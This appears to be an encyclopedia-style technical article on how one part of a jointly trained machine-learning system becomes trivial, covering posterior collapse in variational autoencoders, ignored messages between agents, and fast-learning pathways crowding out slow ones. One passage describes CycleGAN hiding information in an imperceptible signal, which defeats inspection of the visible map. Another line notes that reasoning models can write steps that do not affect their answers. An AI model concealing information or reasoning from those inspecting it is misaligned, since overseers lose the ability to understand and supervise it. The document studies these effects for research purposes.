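# When one component of a jointly trained system collapses into a trivial role

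## What does it mean for a component to become trivial?

A jointly trained system is a machine-learning system with two or more parts that are trained together toward a shared or linked objective. Designers usually want the parts to divide a task. For example, one part might find documents while another answers questions from them, or one part might plan while another carries out the plan. But sometimes training ends with one part performing nearly all of the task, while another sends nothing useful or sends useful information that the rest of the system ignores. That other part then has a trivial role, although it still runs on every input.

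In a well-known case from text generation, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, built a system from two networks. An encoder compressed a whole sentence into a list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder rebuilt the sentence one word at a time from the code and the preceding words. The researchers wanted the code to hold properties of the whole sentence, such as its topic and style. In nearly all of their straightforward training runs, it held nothing. The encoder produced the same spread of codes whatever sentence went in, and the decoder predicted each word from the ones before it, as an ordinary language model does, and scored about as well as one. Specialists call this failure posterior collapse. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, say it may affect only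 some of the numbers in the code.

### Joint training

Training starts from a loss, a number that grows as the system's outputs get worse. For a system that predicts prices, the loss could be the squared difference between predicted and true price, added up over many examples. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares the search for a low loss to finding the lowest point of a landscape in the dark with a ball: let the ball roll a little, stop it, let it roll again. The coordinates of the landscape are the system's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The gradient is the list of slopes, one per parameter, and each training step moves every parameter w a small distance downhill:

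w → w − ε · ∂J/∂w

Here J is the loss and ε is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The method finds a local minimum, where every small step increases the loss, but the loss may be much lower elsewhere.

In a jointly trained system the parameters of all the parts share one landscape. The simplest such system has an input x, two parts a and b that each process it, and a function f that combines what they produce:

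y = f(a(x), b(x))

In the sentence generator, a(x) is the latent code, b(x) is the preceding words and f is the decoder. For a parameter w inside part a, the chain rule of calculus splits the slope into factors:

∂J/∂w = ∂J/∂y · ∂f/∂a · ∂a/∂w

The middle factor measures how strongly the result responds to part a. If f hardly responds, the whole product is close to zero and part a stops improving, however poor its output is. Bowman and colleagues describe how, once the decoder had learned to ignore the code, little or no gradient passed between decoder and encoder, and the system stayed in that state. The loss does not correct this either, because it depends only on y. Any division of labour that yields the same y has the same loss, unless the designers add a term that favours one.

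### A definition by replacement

Whether part a matters is a question about what would happen if its output were different. The natural check is an intervention, a deliberate change to one part's output while the rest of the system stays fixed. Part a has a trivial role if, for nearly every input x, one of these holds:

f(a(x), b(x)) ≈ f(c, b(x)) for some fixed value c

f(a(x), b(x)) ≈ f(a(x′), b(x)) for another input x′ picked at random

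If the collapsed sentence generator receives the code of a sentence about horses while it reconstructs one about groceries, its word predictions don't change. A part is non-trivial if changing its specific content changes the result.

The definition is based on replacing a component rather than removing it, for two reasons. First, a component may supply a fixed quantity that the rest of the system depends on, so deleting it does damage even though a constant would work just as well. Second, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so setting a message to zero can make the receiving network fail even if the message never held useful information. A value taken from another input at least stays within the range used in training.

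"Nearly every" and "≈" leave room for judgement, and triviality comes in degrees. Two quantities from information theory help to measure it. The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and is zero exactly when the two are the same:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)], summed over all outcomes v

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero exactly when the two are independent. Kirsch and Gal (2021), in *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML*, list among its equivalent forms a KL divergence, between the joint distribution of the two variables and the distribution they would have if they were unrelated:

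I(X; A) = KL(p(x, a) ‖ p(x) p(a))

If part a sends a different symbol for each of two equally likely inputs, the mutual information between input and symbol is one bit. If it sends the same symbol for both, the mutual information is zero. Mutual information therefore shows whether a part's output carries information about the input, while the KL divergence between the system's results before and after replacing the part shows whether those results depend on it.

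### Three forms

A component is silent when its output carries almost no information about its input. Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, trained a pair of networks on coloured-grid puzzles. The speaker saw worked examples of a hidden rule and sent eight symbols from an alphabet of thirty-two. The executor saw only those symbols and a new grid, and had to apply the rule to that grid. The speaker learned only from a reward based on whether the executor succeeded. When training included rules of every length from the start, the speaker drifted toward sending nearly the same message whatever it saw, and the pair solved 2.3% of new three-step rules. When training began with one-step rules and added longer ones later, the pair solved 15.8%.

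The messages in Capone's collapsed runs still carried some information. They identified the rule 8 to 10% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing and 24 to 35% for messages from the staged runs. But the collapse sustains itself, because once the messages are uninformative, the executor learns to ignore them, and then no change in the messages can earn the speaker any reward. In healthy reward-trained runs, the executor clearly depended on the speaker, since swapping messages between episodes cut its accuracy per grid cell from 0.81 to 0.36 on unseen two-step rules.

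An ignored component sends information, but its output has almost no effect on the components that receive it. Lowe and colleagues had two agents with partly shared interests play simple games in which the payoff table changed every round and the agents could exchange a symbol before acting. The agents seemed to be communicating, since a sender's symbol helped to predict its next action. In games with two actions per player, the mutual information between message and action was 0.202. When the researchers replaced every message with a random symbol before it reached the other agent, throughout training, the figure fell only to 0.198. The receiver never saw the real messages in that test, so their usefulness could not have produced the correlation. Changing the message had practically no effect on the receiver's choice in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

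In these experiments, the agents' unused messages were informative by accident. The same internal layers produced both an agent's action and its message, so traces of the intended action leaked into the message. With separate networks for the two outputs, the mutual information fell to 0.028. The receiver could already see the payoff table, and a predictor trained on the receiver's inputs guessed the sender's action about as well without the message as with it. A component that sends no information and one whose output is ignored both fail the replacement test, but the first must be made to send information, whereas the second needs a receiver that benefits from using its output.

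The remaining form is harder to spot because the component still affects the result, but not through the meaning its designers gave it. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) studied a system in which one generator turned aerial photographs into street maps and another turned the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded maps that looked realistic and photographs that matched the originals. The rebuilt photographs were suspiciously accurate. One reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof exactly, although the intermediate map showed the roof as plain grey.

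The map held the missing detail in a faint, fine-grained signal invisible to people. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth, large-scale noise had little effect. Chu and colleagues conclude that most of the information about the photograph was in the faint signal rather than in the recognizable map. The signal arose because the loss penalized errors in the rebuilt photograph, but many different photographs correspond to the same map, so a map without hidden information cannot determine which photograph to rebuild.

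Under the definition above, the map as a whole is not trivial, since swapping in another map would change the photograph. The definition has to be applied separately to the content of a(x) that a person would read and to everything else in it. The readable content has a close to trivial role in the reconstruction. This form of triviality is the most awkward for anyone who inspects a part in order to supervise the system, because the part passes a test of whether it matters but still does not show how the system works.

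### What it is not

A part that seems idle may be needed only for inputs that the test didn't include. *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network whose modules each have a preference for certain places in an image. When retrained without that preference, the network lost one percentage point on one visual question-answering test, but fell from 72.9% to chance on another, which measured accuracy on held-out cases. A claim that a part is trivial is therefore always about a particular range of inputs. Some parts are also idle by design. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) describes a predictor that mixes several possible futures. It includes a penalty against unused mixture components, but advises switching the penalty off where designers want few components active.

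Redundancy looks more like triviality. Suppose an alarm sounds if either of two good smoke detectors goes off. If one detector is fixed at "no smoke", the alarm still behaves correctly, so each detector is trivial by the constant-value test. Yet if both are fixed, the alarm never sounds. Feeding one detector a reading from a different occasion is more informative, because the resulting false alarms show that the system does use that detector. Redundancy in language models is less tidy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer, a stage that moves information between words, makes another attention layer increase its effect to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) asks whether a component whose loss the model fully repairs is irrelevant or important but backed up, and finds no clear answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that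 searches that work by disrupting components can miss those with either-or redundancy. A backup that would take over when needed is harmless and often useful. Duplicated information becomes a problem when it leaves a part with nothing to add and the part's receiver never learns to use it, as happened with the messages in the payoff games.

The word "collapse" also describes other phenomena. In a generative adversarial network, a generator learns to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from real ones, and mode collapse occurs when it produces only a few kinds of sample. Other generators can lose variety too. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) describes solutions in which two starting clusters of points end in one target cluster and another target gets none. In these cases the range of outputs shrinks, but every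 component may still have a substantial role. Loss of variety overlaps with a component becoming trivial only at the extreme, where a generator makes the same picture from every random seed and the seed has therefore become trivial.

In neural collapse, which occurs late in the training of classifiers, the internal descriptions of all images in a class draw together toward a single point. Swapping the descriptions of two cats then doesn't change the answer, but swapping a cat's for a dog's does, so the classifier still depends on the part that produces them. In model collapse, successive models gradually lose the rarer features of the original data because each is trained on text or images that earlier models generated. This problem comes from the data and can occur in a model that isn't divided into components.

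### Why good accuracy can hide it

Overall accuracy depends on y, and a trivial part is by definition one whose specific output hardly affects y. Whether a trivial part hurts performance depends largely on whether the system has a bypass, a route from input to result that does not pass through the part. Capone's executor had no bypass for the hidden rule, so when the speaker went silent, the scores fell and the fault was visible. The sentence generator had a very good bypass, the preceding words, and it scored the same as a model with no code at all.

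Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* that a system's accuracy may barely change when one component becomes nearly trivial. They studied a system with one language-model agent that plans and monitors and another that reasons step by step. To measure influence, they blocked the model's attention to one agent's step and computed the KL divergence between its next-step predictions with and without the block. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. After training, the reasoning agent's influence had dropped well below the planner's, and it often just summarised or copied what the planner had written. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, went from 75.0 to 74.4. A developer tracking only accuracy would see that training had not helped much, but would have no reason to suspect that one agent had nearly stopped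 contributing.

In classifiers that combine several kinds of input, such as sound and video, a dominant input can suppress a weaker one so much that the combined system does worse than some single-input systems, according to *Adaptive Redundancy Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Refinement* (2025). A developer will notice this loss only by also training a single-input system for comparison. A higher score is ambiguous too. Lowe and colleagues point out that when one communicating system earns more reward than another, its agents may have learned to act better rather than to communicate better.

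The pattern occurs in systems that otherwise have little in common. Variational autoencoders, which include the sentence generator, can stop using their codes, and networks with several kinds of input can come to rely on one. A language model with a search tool may answer from memory without using the documents it retrieves. In actor-critic learning, one network chooses actions and another scores them, and the balance between the two can fail. Teams of agents that share a reward may leave the work to one member. Self-explaining models can produce explanations that convey an answer without justifying it, and reasoning language models can write out steps that do not affect their answers.

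## Why do decoders stop using the latent code in variational autoencoders?

The sentence generator described above is a variational autoencoder, a type of model that learns to describe data compactly and to generate new examples. Its encoder does not give each input x a single latent code z. It outputs a probability distribution over codes, written q(z|x). This is usually a bell curve for each number in the code, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that depend on x. During training the system draws a code from that distribution:

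z = μ(x) + σ(x) · ε

where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The decoder, p(x|z), gives a probability to every possible x once the code is known. The prior, p(z), is a distribution over codes that does not depend on any input, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. To generate something new, one draws a code from the prior and passes it to the decoder.

Posterior collapse means that q(z|x) equals p(z) for every input. Different researchers have attributed it to the decoder, the encoder, the training objective and the data.

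### The evidence lower bound

Ideally, training would maximize log p(x), the log probability that the prior and decoder together give to the real data. Computing it means averaging over every possible code, which is usually infeasible. Training therefore maximizes a quantity that is never larger, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) ≤ log p(x)

The first term measures reconstruction. E stands for an average over codes drawn from q(z|x), and the term is high when those codes lead the decoder to give the original input a high probability. The second term is a penalty on any difference between the encoder's distribution and the prior. For one number in the code it equals

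KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The penalty has a purpose. Without it, as Bowman and colleagues explain, the encoder would shrink σ almost to zero and give each training sentence practically its own point. A code drawn from the prior would then tend to land between those points, where the decoder has had no training. But the penalty also applies to information. Its average over the data has two parts:

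average KL = I(X; Z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here I(X; Z) is the mutual information between input and code, and q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. Demisse (2026) points out in *λ-VAE* that training pushes both parts down without distinguishing between them. Each nat of information the code carries about the input adds at least a nat to the average penalty, so using the code raises the bound only if reconstruction improves by more than the penalty grows.

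The same bound has a second form, which some of the explanations below rely on:

ELBO(x) = log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The exact posterior p(z|x) is the distribution over codes that Bayes' rule gives for x under the current decoder. The encoder approximates it, and the bound equals log p(x) when the approximation is perfect.

### The sentence model in numbers

Bowman and colleagues measured the average cost of a test sentence from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. The cost is the negative log probability, so lower is better. An ordinary language model had a cost of 100 nats, and the collapsed autoencoder, with a KL term of zero, matched it. Once the researchers added countermeasures that brought the code into use, the total was 101, made up of 99 for reconstruction and 2 for the penalty. The code saved one nat and cost two. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the autoencoder,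 whose figure is a bound, while the language model's is exact.)

The result reversed when Bowman and colleagues hid all the preceding words from both decoders. The language model's loss rose to 135 nats and the autoencoder's to 125, of which 15 was the penalty. Using the code now reduced the reconstruction loss by 25 nats, more than the 15 nats the penalty added. This is good evidence that the decoder had been relying on the preceding words instead of the code, although it doesn't show why use of the code fell all the way to zero in ordinary training. They suspected that noise in the sampled code disturbs the decoder early in training, so the decoder first learns to ignore the code and predict from the words, which is easier.

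### A case small enough to solve

Lucas and colleagues studied variational autoencoders whose encoder and decoder are both linear, because their best solutions can be written down exactly. In the smallest version, the data are single numbers with mean 0 and variance v. The decoder multiplies the code by a weight w and adds noise of variance s:

x = w·z + noise

Since z has variance 1 under the prior, the model predicts that x has variance w² + s. The likelihood is highest when this prediction is as close as possible to v, so for a fixed s

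best w² = max(0, v − s)

The exact posterior for z then has variance s / (w² + s), and the code carries ½ log((w² + s) / s) nats about x. For data with v = 4:

| Decoder noise s | Best w² | Variance of z given x | Information in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.69 nats |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 nats |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At s = 1, the code carries exactly one bit. At s = 5, the noise alone gives the model more spread than the data have, so any non-zero weight makes the fit worse and the code carries no information. Collapse can therefore occur without a powerful decoder or a poor encoder, since this decoder is as weak as possible and the encoder can match the exact posterior perfectly.

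If training can also adjust s, every combination with w² + s = 4 fits the data equally well. The bound is the same at s = 1, where the code carries 0.69 nats, as at s = 4, where it carries none.

### A decoder that can do without the code

Ties of this kind are the subject of Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*. They call the reconstruction cost the distortion, D, and the KL term the rate, R, so that −ELBO = D + R. The two quantities bracket the information in the code:

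H − D ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ R

where H is the entropy of the data, a constant that measures how unpredictable they are. If the encoder, decoder and prior could take any form, the best achievable solutions would all satisfy D + R = H. At one end of that line the code is silent and the decoder models the data alone (R = 0, D = H). At the other the code holds everything and reconstruction is perfect (R = H, D = 0). All of these solutions have the same ELBO.

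Alemi and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, generated by adding noise to a hidden variable with two possible values. The hidden variable shared 0.5 nats of information with the observations. Ordinary ELBO training reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly, but with a rate of 0.0002 nats. When trained toward a rate of 0.5 nats, the same model reached 0.4999 and reproduced the distribution equally well, and its codes formed two clusters that matched the hidden values. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results.

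One experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, used a decoder that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. Two versions of the model, trained with slightly different weights on the KL term, had ELBOs of −80.6 and −80.3. The first had a rate of 0.0004 nats and reconstructed an 8 as a 3. The second had a rate of 6.2 nats and preserved the digit's identity and stroke width. Both generated good new digits. A developer who compared only the ELBOs would have seen a difference of less than half a percent.

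A tie explains why collapse can happen, but not why it happens so often. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, supply a reason for the tie to break against the code. Their argument treats the model as a way of transmitting data to a receiver who has the same model:

1. The sender draws a code z from q(z|x) and transmits it, which costs −log p(z).
2. The sender transmits x given that code, which costs −log p(x|z).
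3. Since many codes would have served, the sender can let a second message determine which one to draw. The receiver, having decoded x, can run the encoder and recover that message. This refunds −log q(z|x).

The average net cost is exactly −ELBO. It also has a floor:

average cost ≥ H + average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

So using the code adds a penalty whenever the encoder only approximates the exact posterior, as it does in nearly all practical models. A decoder that can predict the data perfectly from context can avoid this penalty by ignoring the code, because the exact posterior is then the prior, which the encoder can match without error. Chen and colleagues conclude that such a decoder should leave the code unused even if training finds the best possible solution. More generally, the code holds only what the decoder cannot model from nearby context.

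The argument is sound, but it assumes that the decoder can model the data fully without the latent code. In theory, a recurrent network like the one in the sentence model can represent any distribution over sentences. But a network with limited size and training may leave much of the variation in the data for a code to explain.

### An encoder that lags behind

*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) examines early training using the second form of the bound. The term log p(x) rewards a decoder that makes good use of the code, while the KL term pulls the encoder's distribution and the exact posterior toward each other. At the start, neither distribution depends on the input. If the decoder begins to associate codes with inputs before the encoder has learned to produce matching codes, the two distributions diverge,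 and the quickest way to bring them back together may be for the decoder to drop the association.

This happened in an experiment with artificial sequences and a code consisting of one number. For each of 500 held-out sequences, the experiment compared the mean of the exact posterior with the mean the encoder produced. Both sets of means began near zero. Then the exact means spread out, so the decoder had started to use the code, but the encoder's means stayed where they were. Later the exact means returned to zero, and the model had collapsed.

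The researchers then changed only the order of the updates. Before each decoder update, they trained the encoder until it stopped improving. They returned to ordinary training once the mutual information between input and code stopped rising, usually within five passes through the data. The two sets of means now moved away from zero together and ended roughly equal. Both runs used the same architecture and objective, so the difference must come from the path that training took. This is the clearest evidence that relative learning speed, which matters in many jointly trained systems, can determine whether the decoder keeps using the code.

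It also shows that the coding argument doesn't explain every case of collapse. On two collections of online text and one of handwritten characters, He and colleagues' models gave better held-out likelihoods than strong decoders with no latent code. In those cases, ordinary training was missing a better solution than collapse.

### A trap already in the likelihood

Lucas and colleagues proved that, in the linear model, every local maximum of the ELBO is also a local maximum of the likelihood. The KL term therefore adds no new local maxima in that model, although many researchers have blamed it for collapse because it directly rewards a match with the prior.

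Their formulas show when training cannot escape collapse. Suppose the data vary in two directions, with variances 4 and 1, and the code is still a single number. If training can adjust the noise variance s, the best solution has s = 1 and w² = 3, with the code describing the wider direction. A collapsed model would set s to the average variance, 2.5. Because this is less than 4, a small weight in the wider direction improves the fit, and training can escape. If the designers instead fix s at 5, above both variances, no small weight improves the fit in either direction, and the model stays collapsed.

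Deep networks partly follow this pattern. Lucas and colleagues trained models with 200-number codes on MNIST and counted a number as collapsed if its KL was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of inputs. They found that 90% of the numbers collapsed when the noise variance was fixed at 10, compared with 27% at 1, 3% at 0.1, and none at 0.01. The relation was less regular on photographs of faces, where 3% collapsed at a noise variance of 1 but 33% at 0.1.

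Collapse also persisted when the networks learned the noise variance. Models that started from a variance of 10 ended near 1.3 with 74% of the code collapsed, while those that started from 0.001 ended near 1.2 with 27% collapsed. That such different amounts of collapse occurred at similar final variances suggests that training can get stuck in deep models in ways that it does not in the linear model. The highest ELBO among the runs with learned noise, −1,004.6, came with 58% of the code collapsed, so the least collapsed model did not have the best bound.

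Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extend the linear threshold to deep networks with Gaussian noise in the decoder. They asked when small changes to the collapsed solution stop improving the bound. The answer is that collapse becomes stable when

s > the largest variance of the data in any direction

For one-dimensional data, this is the condition s > v from the worked example. It does not depend on the networks' architecture. In tests on artificial data with a largest variance of 1, the KL term fell to zero as s reached 1. For small, simplified photographs from CIFAR-10, the predicted threshold was 23.78, and the KL term vanished near that value. The predicted and observed thresholds agreed similarly well for convolutional networks trained on images of clothing.

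Li and colleagues compare the change to a phase transition in physics, such as a magnet losing its magnetism at a critical temperature. The KL curves they fitted fall to about zero at the threshold and stay there, so the KL term has a kink rather than the discontinuity they describe. Their derivation treats the data as Gaussian after rescaling, so the criterion is of little use for a sentence model, whose decoder outputs word probabilities and has no noise variance to compare with the data.

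### Codes that the data do not determine

A more abstract account gives a condition that is equivalent to collapse. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* calls a latent variable non-identifiable, at a given setting of the decoder, if every value of the code gives the data the same likelihood. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that the exact posterior collapses if and only if this holds. The proof needs only Bayes' rule:

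p(z|x) = p(z) · p(x|z) / p(x)

If p(x|z) is the same for every z, it equals p(x), and the posterior equals the prior. By the same reasoning, if the posterior equals the prior for every x, then p(x|z) is the same for every z. In the worked example, this happens when w = 0, because the decoder then gives the same prediction for every code.

The theorem shows that collapse does not require an approximate encoder, but it does not explain how training reaches such a decoder. It also does not cover the middle of He and colleagues' experiment, when the exact posterior depended on the input but the encoder's output did not.

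Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, connects posterior collapse to a much older dispute. In the 1920s the psychologist Charles Spearman explained scores on many mental tests by one hidden factor, general intelligence. Critics replied that different constructed factors would fit the same scores. A model with p observed scores has one noise term per score plus the hidden factors, so there are more unknowns than scores and the scores cannot determine them all. Peeters regards posterior collapse as a reflection of this problem, and as a pervasive feature of deep generative models rather than a result of how people train them.

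The two problems are connected, but they differ in degree. In the worked example with s = 1, z cannot be recovered exactly from x, because a variance of 0.25 remains, but the code still carries 0.69 nats and the decoder uses them. Collapse is the extreme case in which nothing about z can be recovered. He and colleagues also prevented collapse by changing only the order of training, which is hard to explain if training plays no part in it.

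### The widening variance

Demisse explains this by tracking σ, the spread of the encoder's distribution, for each number in the code separately. When σ is below 1, the KL term pushes it up with a force of 1/σ − σ, which is about 2(1 − σ) when σ is close to 1. Reconstruction normally pushes σ down, because a less noisy code is more useful. If the reconstruction force fades faster than the KL force as σ grows, the KL term dominates and σ settles at 1. Demisse calls this gradient imbalance and expects it to be most severe in decoders that predict each element from earlier ones.

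A second effect makes collapse cheaper. If the encoder's means vary across inputs with variance S, the information that survives the sampling noise is approximately

I ≈ ½ log(1 + S/σ²)

In the worked example with s = 1, S is 0.75 and σ² is 0.25, which again gives 0.69 nats. As σ rises, less of the encoder's signal reaches the decoder, so the decoder responds less to the code, which further weakens the force that was keeping σ small.

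In the linear case, the two forces balance at σ² = s / (w² + s), so σ reaches 1 only when the decoder's weight w reaches 0. This suggests that the widening is as much a result of the decoder ignoring the code as a cause of it. In theory, a number in the code is in danger of collapse when the ratio of the reconstruction force to the KL force falls below 1, but on CIFAR-10 the ratio that separated active from collapsed numbers was about 0.006. That threshold separated them with 99.8% accuracy, though a developer would have to find a new one for each model and dataset.

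Demisse compared two models with pixel-by-pixel decoders. Their scores on CIFAR-10 were almost equal, at 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension (lower is better), but 378 of the 512 numbers in the ordinary model's code had collapsed. None had collapsed in the other model, which was trained with a modified sampling step, and its decoder was six times as sensitive to the code by one measure.

### Which explanations are compatible?

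Most of these explanations are compatible, because they concern different things. Non-identifiability describes a collapsed decoder. Chen, Alemi and their colleagues consider how good the collapsed solution is compared with others. Lucas, Li and their colleagues examine whether training can leave it. Work by He and colleagues and by Demisse describes how training reaches it. For example, in one model of sentences, the decoder might predict so well from context that the code is nearly worthless, while the encoder learns too slowly for the model to gain even the remaining benefit.

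Researchers disagree about which conditions are necessary for collapse. The linear case shows that collapse does not require a powerful decoder, an inaccurate encoder or a faulty bound. The experiment by He and colleagues shows that collapse can occur even when the same networks could reach a better solution. No single cause explains both results, so a remedy that works for one model may fail for another.

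### Remedies and what they cost

Bowman and colleagues introduced KL annealing for the sentence model. They multiplied the KL term by a weight β that rose gradually from 0 to 1. At first the encoder could store information without penalty, as in an ordinary autoencoder. In a typical run the KL term rose sharply, fell sharply as the penalty took effect, and then slowly rose again as the model learned to encode information more efficiently. The drawbacks are that someone has to tune the schedule and that training does not maximize a valid bound while β is below 1.

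More seriously, the benefit may not last. Lucas and colleagues raised β from 0 to 1 over the first 100 passes through the data, with the decoder's noise fixed. After 80 passes, fewer of the code's numbers had collapsed than in ordinary training, but collapse had returned by the end. They report that this typically happens once the full penalty is restored. This follows from Li and colleagues' criterion, since collapse under a weighted penalty is stable when β·s exceeds the largest variance in the data. For v = 4 and s = 5, the code carries information while β is below 0.8 but collapses again above it. Annealing worked better when the networks also learned the noise level, because s could shrink while the penalty was low.

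One can also keep β below 1 permanently. Alemi and colleagues recommend this as a simple fix, and with β = 0.1 their digit model reached a rate of 156 nats and almost pixel-perfect reconstructions. But its ELBO fell to −161, and digits generated from the prior were very poor. Training toward a chosen rate, as in their artificial example, avoids having to search for a suitable β, but someone must still decide how much information the code should hold.

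Free bits set a threshold for the KL term of each number in the code. As Lucas and colleagues describe the method, training ignores the term's gradient below that threshold, so the encoder can store that much information without penalty. They cite reports that the method makes training less stable, and Demisse attributes abrupt changes in the gradient to it. Delta-VAEs build a minimum KL term into the model by choosing an encoder and a prior that can never match exactly, and the size of this minimum is another setting to tune. For example, if the encoder's variance could not exceed 0.5 while the prior's was 1, the KL term could never fall below about 0.10 nats per number.

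Neither method guarantees that the code is informative, although Demisse says that free bits do. The KL term includes both the mutual information between the input and the code and the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. An encoder that gave every input the same distribution, with mean 1 and variance 1, would have a KL of half a nat and convey nothing. A minimum KL removes the benefit of matching the prior exactly, but the code must still be useful to the decoder.

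Training the encoder more intensively, as He and colleagues did, leaves the model and the bound unchanged but takes longer. They describe their method as much faster than earlier ones of similar quality, one of which took more than ten times as long as ordinary training. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) objects that the method is still too slow compared with an ordinary variational autoencoder. Extra encoder training also can't help where the likelihood itself favours an unused code, as it does with s = 5 in the worked example.

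Demisse's remedy reduces the noise in the sampled code but computes the penalty as if the noise were unchanged. On MNIST this cut the collapsed numbers in the code from 16 of 30 to one. Since the penalty no longer matches the distribution the decoder receives, the objective is not the ordinary ELBO, and its scores are not strictly comparable with those of other models. The strongest setting reconstructed handwritten characters best but generated clearly worse new ones, because the codes had drifted from the prior.

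The remaining approach is to weaken the decoder. In word dropout, Bowman and colleagues randomly replaced some of the preceding words with a marker for an unknown word, so that the decoder had to rely more on the code. In the extreme version, which hides every preceding word, the code carried far more information on the Penn Treebank, but the total loss rose from 101 nats to 125.

Chen and colleagues weaken the decoder more selectively. In their image models, the decoder predicts each pixel from a small window of neighbours. It can still model texture, which depends on nearby pixels, but an object's shape extends beyond the window, so the code has to carry it. Together with a more flexible prior, this produced record likelihoods on several image collections, so restricting the decoder does not necessarily make the model worse. However, the designers must know in advance which information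 they want in the code and choose a window too small to supply it.

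## Why does the part that learns fastest take over the task?

When several parts train on one loss, each part learns from the error that the whole system still makes. A part that reduces this error quickly therefore weakens the signal from which slower parts learn. In posterior collapse, for example, a decoder that predicts well from the preceding words leaves little error for the latent code to reduce. A retriever that starts out too poor to help a language model also gets little signal to learn from, as does an agent whose teammates already earn the shared reward.

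Suppose one encoder processes sound and another processes images, and a final layer adds up their contributions to predict a label. In simplified form, *Adaptive Redundancy Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Refinement* gives the two gradients as

sound encoder: J₁ · W₁ · (prediction − answer)

image encoder: J₂ · W₂ · (prediction − answer)

J measures how an encoder's output responds to its parameters, and W is the weight that the final layer gives that output. The last factor is the same in both lines, so once sound alone brings the prediction close to the answer, the image encoder's gradient also approaches zero, however little that encoder has learned. Meanwhile, the faster encoder's W grows, which increases its gradient and widens its lead.

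### Two pathways and one error

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Two pathways receive the same target, one multiplied by 2 and the other by 1, so either could reproduce it perfectly. These multipliers are the pathways' strengths. Each pathway passes its input through two weights in turn, p and q, like a network with two layers, and its overall effect is their product u = p·q. The output is the sum of the two pathways. If the target has variance 1, the missing fraction of the target and the loss are

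e = 1 − 2u₁ − u₂

J = ½e²

Gradient flow is an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. For a pathway of strength s, it changes the weights at the rates dp/dt = s·q·e and dq/dt = s·p·e, so the product rule gives

du/dt = s · (p² + q²) · e

If p and q start equal they stay equal, and p² + q² = 2u. The result is

du/dt = 2 · s · u · e

A pathway therefore grows in proportion to its present size, like money at compound interest. The strong pathway's rate is 4e and the weak one's is 2e. Since both contain the same error, the strong rate is always double the weak rate, and when u₂ has grown by a factor k, u₁ has grown by k². Training stops when the error reaches zero. If both products start at 0.001, that happens when

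2 · 0.001 · k² + 0.001 · k = 1

which gives k ≈ 22.1. The weak pathway has then grown to 0.022 and supplies 2.2% of the output. The strong pathway has grown to 0.489 and, after the doubling of its input, supplies 97.8%. A twofold difference in the inputs has become a 44-fold difference in what the pathways contribute.

The weak pathway could have learned the whole task alone, reaching the halfway point in a little over twice the time the strong pathway needs alone. When the two are trained together, the weak pathway stops at 2% because no error remains to drive further learning.

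With only one weight per pathway, the growth rate is s·e and no longer depends on the pathway's size. If both weights start at zero, the strong pathway's weight is always twice the weak one's. Its input is also twice as large, so the pathways split the task 80 to 20. A second weight makes the split more uneven because a pathway that is behind then learns more slowly.

A smaller start sharpens the effect further:

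| Starting product | Strong pathway's share | Weak pathway's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93.2% | 6.8% |
| 0.001 | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.000001 | 99.93% | 0.07% |

When the starting product is small, the weak share is roughly the square root of half that product. A smaller product has to grow more before the error disappears, so the difference in growth rates compounds for longer.

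Where the pathways join also matters. If they merge after their first weight and share the second, the shared weight speeds up both equally, and the split from a very small start is again 80 to 20. This agrees with a more general result for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. The deeper the layer where the inputs combine, the longer the network spends learning from just one of them.

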